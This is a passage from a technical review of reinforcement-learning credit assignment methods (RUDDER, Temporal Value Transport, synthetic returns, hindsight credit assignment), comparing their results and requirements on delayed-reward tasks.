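In Bowling, the points arrive only at the end of a turn, more than 200 frames after it starts. RUDDER moved them to the moments when the player steers the ball towards the pins, which is good evidence that the predictor found the relevant actions. In Skiing, the penalties also come only at the end of the run, but RUDDER made no difference there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trace most of the failures to the LSTM, including false rewards in Hero and overfitting to the first levels in Q*bert.

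To save computing time, the researchers also cut the Atari games into pieces of 512 steps instead of using complete episodes. They passed gradients back through at most 128 steps and used PPO's value estimate in place of the rewards after an unfinished piece. Delays longer than one piece therefore still require bootstrapping, which may partly explain the result in Skiing.

### Sending value back through a memory

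An agent that looks up an old memory in order to predict its reward has already found a link between the two moments. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, used this link to assign credit. Their agent stores a summary of every step in an external memory and retrieves old summaries by attention. When it reads from the memory strongly enough at some step t′, Temporal Value Transport (TVT) adds part of the value estimate at t′ to the reward of each earlier step t:

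rₜ ← rₜ + α w(t) V(t′)

Here w(t) is the share of attention that the memory of step t received, and α (0.9 in one task) slightly reduces the value with each transfer. TVT leaves out steps within 1/(1 − γ) steps of the reading because ordinary TD can handle them.

In a left-right task with thirty wait states and γ = 0.96, the turn lies just outside the 25 steps that TVT excludes. At the last view before the reward, the agent must recall which way it turned to predict whether the reward will be 1 or 0. If 80% of its attention goes to the memory that shows a left turn, TVT adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 to the reward at the step that memory came from. Because the summaries contain the previous action, this is the step after the turn. TD still has to carry the credit back over that one step, which it can do if the agent's internal state distinguishes the two roads there.

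The agent also avoids much of the circular problem that makes recurrent memories hard to train. Its summaries must contain enough information to reconstruct the latest image, action and reward, so training encourages it to store the turn before it has learned that the turn matters.

In the task Active Visual Match, the agent had to find a coloured square in a two-room maze, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then choose the square of the same colour. Looking for the first square earned no immediate reward. In an easier version that showed the square automatically, the right choice earned 10 points and random choices averaged 3.25. Without TVT, the same agent scored about 4.5 in the active version, because it sometimes saw the square by accident. With TVT, it learned to look for the square, even when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds.

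Key-to-Door is closer to the left-right task. The agent can pick up a key, then collects apples, and at the end can open a door only if it has the key. Walking to the door is right with or without the key, so the policy needs no memory there, but predicting the reward requires remembering whether the agent picked up the key. The agent with TVT learned to take the key, while agents without TVT didn't do so reliably. In a longer task with a key, a door and a colour match separated by two apple phases, TVT passed value back twice, as an agent would need to do in a tree with two decisions.

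Hung and colleagues also showed why the other agents failed at Key-to-Door. An ordinary LSTM agent without discounting learned to take the key when the apple rewards varied little, but its performance fell as their variance rose. The difficulty was noise from unrelated rewards. TVT reduces this noise, and in the key phase the variance of its returns was nearly a hundred times lower than that of the full return.

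TVT can assign value to steps that didn't contribute to the reward, because an agent may consult its memory for reasons unrelated to reward. On one task that needed memory but no long-term credit assignment, an agent with TVT did slightly worse than the same agent without it. TVT never triggered in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward requires a long and exact sequence of moves.

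### Synthetic returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, treated the problem as a regression. A network predicts the current reward as a sum of contributions from all earlier states in the episode:

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) Σ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ)

The sum runs over the steps k before t. The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone, and the gate g(sₜ), between 0 and 1, sets how much past states count. After training, c(s) estimates how much being in state s will add to some later reward. As soon as the agent enters s, it receives a weighted sum of this "synthetic return" and the ordinary reward, and TD learns from that sum.

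In a delayed version of the game Catch, each episode has 20 balls, and the agent learns only at the end how many it caught. The agent with synthetic returns caught all 20 after 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million. The synthetic return rose at each catch, although the points came much later. In a small grid version of Key-to-Door, with 60 steps of apple collecting, only the agent with synthetic returns learned to take the key consistently.

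The best-known result is for Skiing, where RUDDER had made no difference. Raposo and colleagues' agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57, the earlier record holder, with both figures taken from the best runs. Raposo and colleagues trained the agent on synthetic rewards alone in this game. They also report large differences between random seeds and strong sensitivity to settings. Pignatelli and colleagues likewise describe the method as stable only within a narrow range of settings.

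The equation also shows that the gate works best if past states matter at only one later moment. It shows too that the regression can't determine which of two states should get the credit if they always occur together.

For look-alike observations, the most important limit is that c depends on a state, not an action. In most of the experiments, that state was the network's encoding of the current image. In the left-right task, the sum is therefore the same on both roads, and the regression cannot explain the reward unless the state includes the last action or some memory of it.

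In the tree with a separate image for each decision, the second decision image on the correct branch predicts a higher reward than its counterpart on the wrong branch, so the agent would receive a larger synthetic return on reaching it. But one-step TD would still lose this difference in the look-alike corridor before carrying it back to the first turn. A policy network with memory could avoid this. The agents of Raposo and colleagues had an LSTM in the policy, which might have been enough.

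### Looking back from the outcome

Given that an episode ended a certain way, how likely is it that the agent had turned left? Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, based a method on this question. A network learns the hindsight probability h(a | x, y) that the agent took action a in state x, given that it later reached state y. Dividing it by π(a | x), the policy's own probability of that action, shows how relevant the action was. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching y. The action value is then

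Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[Σ γᵏ (h(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x)) Rₖ]

where Xₖ and Rₖ are the state and the reward k steps later. The average is over episodes that begin with any action, so an episode with a left turn also updates the value of turning right.

Suppose the two roads in the left-right task end at visibly different places, the agent turns left half the time, and there is no discounting. At the rewarded end, the hindsight probability of left is 1, so the ratio is 2 for left and 0 for right. Half of all episodes end there with a reward of 1, so left gets a value of ½ × 2 = 1 and right gets 0. If the two ends look alike, both ratios are 1 and both turns get a value of ½. This version needs no memory of the turn, but the turn must be identifiable from the place where the reward arrives.

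A second version uses the observed return Z in place of a later state. It estimates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, as

(1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, Z)) Z

It doesn't matter here whether the ends look alike. In the left-right task, the estimated advantage of left is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, which is correct. The estimate for right is 0, although its true advantage is −0.5. The theorem behind the formula requires that every action can lead to every return, and turning right never leads to a return of 1. The formula still ranks the two actions correctly in this case.

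If each turn leads to the other's outcome one time in ten, the condition holds and the formula gives turning right its true advantage of −0.4. But this average comes entirely from the one right turn in ten that succeeds, which gets a credit of −4, while the failures get 0. An agent could therefore need many episodes to estimate the advantage accurately.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on a task called Delayed Effect, which is nearly the same as the left-right task. A first choice leads through a chain of look-alike states to a reward or a penalty at the end. They averaged 100 runs of each method. An actor-critic agent with three-step returns failed on a chain of five, as the calculations for shared views predict. Full Monte Carlo returns solved the task without noise but did worse when the intermediate rewards were random. This noise affected the version that uses later states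 least. The version that uses returns did about as well as Monte Carlo, because the noise was part of the return it had to learn from.

The version based on states worked because the end states in this task are distinguishable. In another of their tasks, where state identities were hidden, it failed, but the version based on returns still worked. If the recorded run stops early, the formula for states can end with a value estimate. But if it stops at W, the ratio there is 1 and the estimate is the same for both turns, so the run has to include the reward for the turns to get different credit.

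All these tasks were small, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger ones to later work. The main obstacle is the hindsight probability, which the agent usually doesn't know, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning it from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses practical difficulties in estimating the ratio for policy gradients. Dividing the hindsight probability by the policy's probability magnifies small errors when the policy rarely takes the action. If it takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.02 in the hindsight probability changes the ratio by 2.

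### What each method needs

In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues group RUDDER, TVT and synthetic returns together as methods that divide the return among the steps of an episode, and report that they improve learning under long delays. They place hindsight credit assignment among methods that evaluate actions using later outcomes, and list it as a way to handle sparse feedback. The Hebbian module would fit best with eligibility traces, in the group that uses elapsed time as a guide to relevance. They note that methods in the first group have consistently improved results in experiments but lack proofs that they assign credit better than TD. RUDDER's theorems don't supply that proof, because they describe an ideal redistribution and can't guarantee that a trained LSTM will come close to it.

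The requirements matter more than the grouping for an agent with look-alike observations.

| Method | What the observations must show | Memory | Experience needed for each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian module | Which decision the agent faces | Decaying traces | One step at a time, with the reward in the same episode |
| RUDDER | The decision and the action taken | A predictor that retains the turn | Complete episodes, or long pieces of them |
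| TVT | The action, in a stored summary | A searchable record of the episode | A run that contains both the turn and the later reading |
| Synthetic returns | The result of the action, soon after it | A list of past states | Short runs, plus the stored states |
| Hindsight, by state | The action's result, where the reward arrives | None | A run that reaches the reward |
| Hindsight, by return | Which decision the agent faces | None | Complete episodes |

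The tree with separate decision images meets the requirements of the Hebbian module, RUDDER and the version of hindsight credit assignment that uses returns. It also meets those of full Monte Carlo returns, which need no extra network. The tree has none of the unrelated rewards that made Monte Carlo learning struggle in Key-to-Door and Delayed Effect. On such a tree, the more elaborate methods are worth using only if they can learn from fewer successes than Monte Carlo returns need.

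All of these methods need some successes to learn from. RUDDER's Atari version started training its predictor only after it had stored 32 episodes with at least two different returns. TVT needs enough rewards for the agent to learn which memory predicts them, and a hindsight network can't associate a turn with an outcome it has never seen. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest judging methods by the lowest rate of successful episodes from which they can still learn, and regard finding that rate as a fundamental open question. The tree task suits this measurement because an experimenter can calculate the success rate for any setting.
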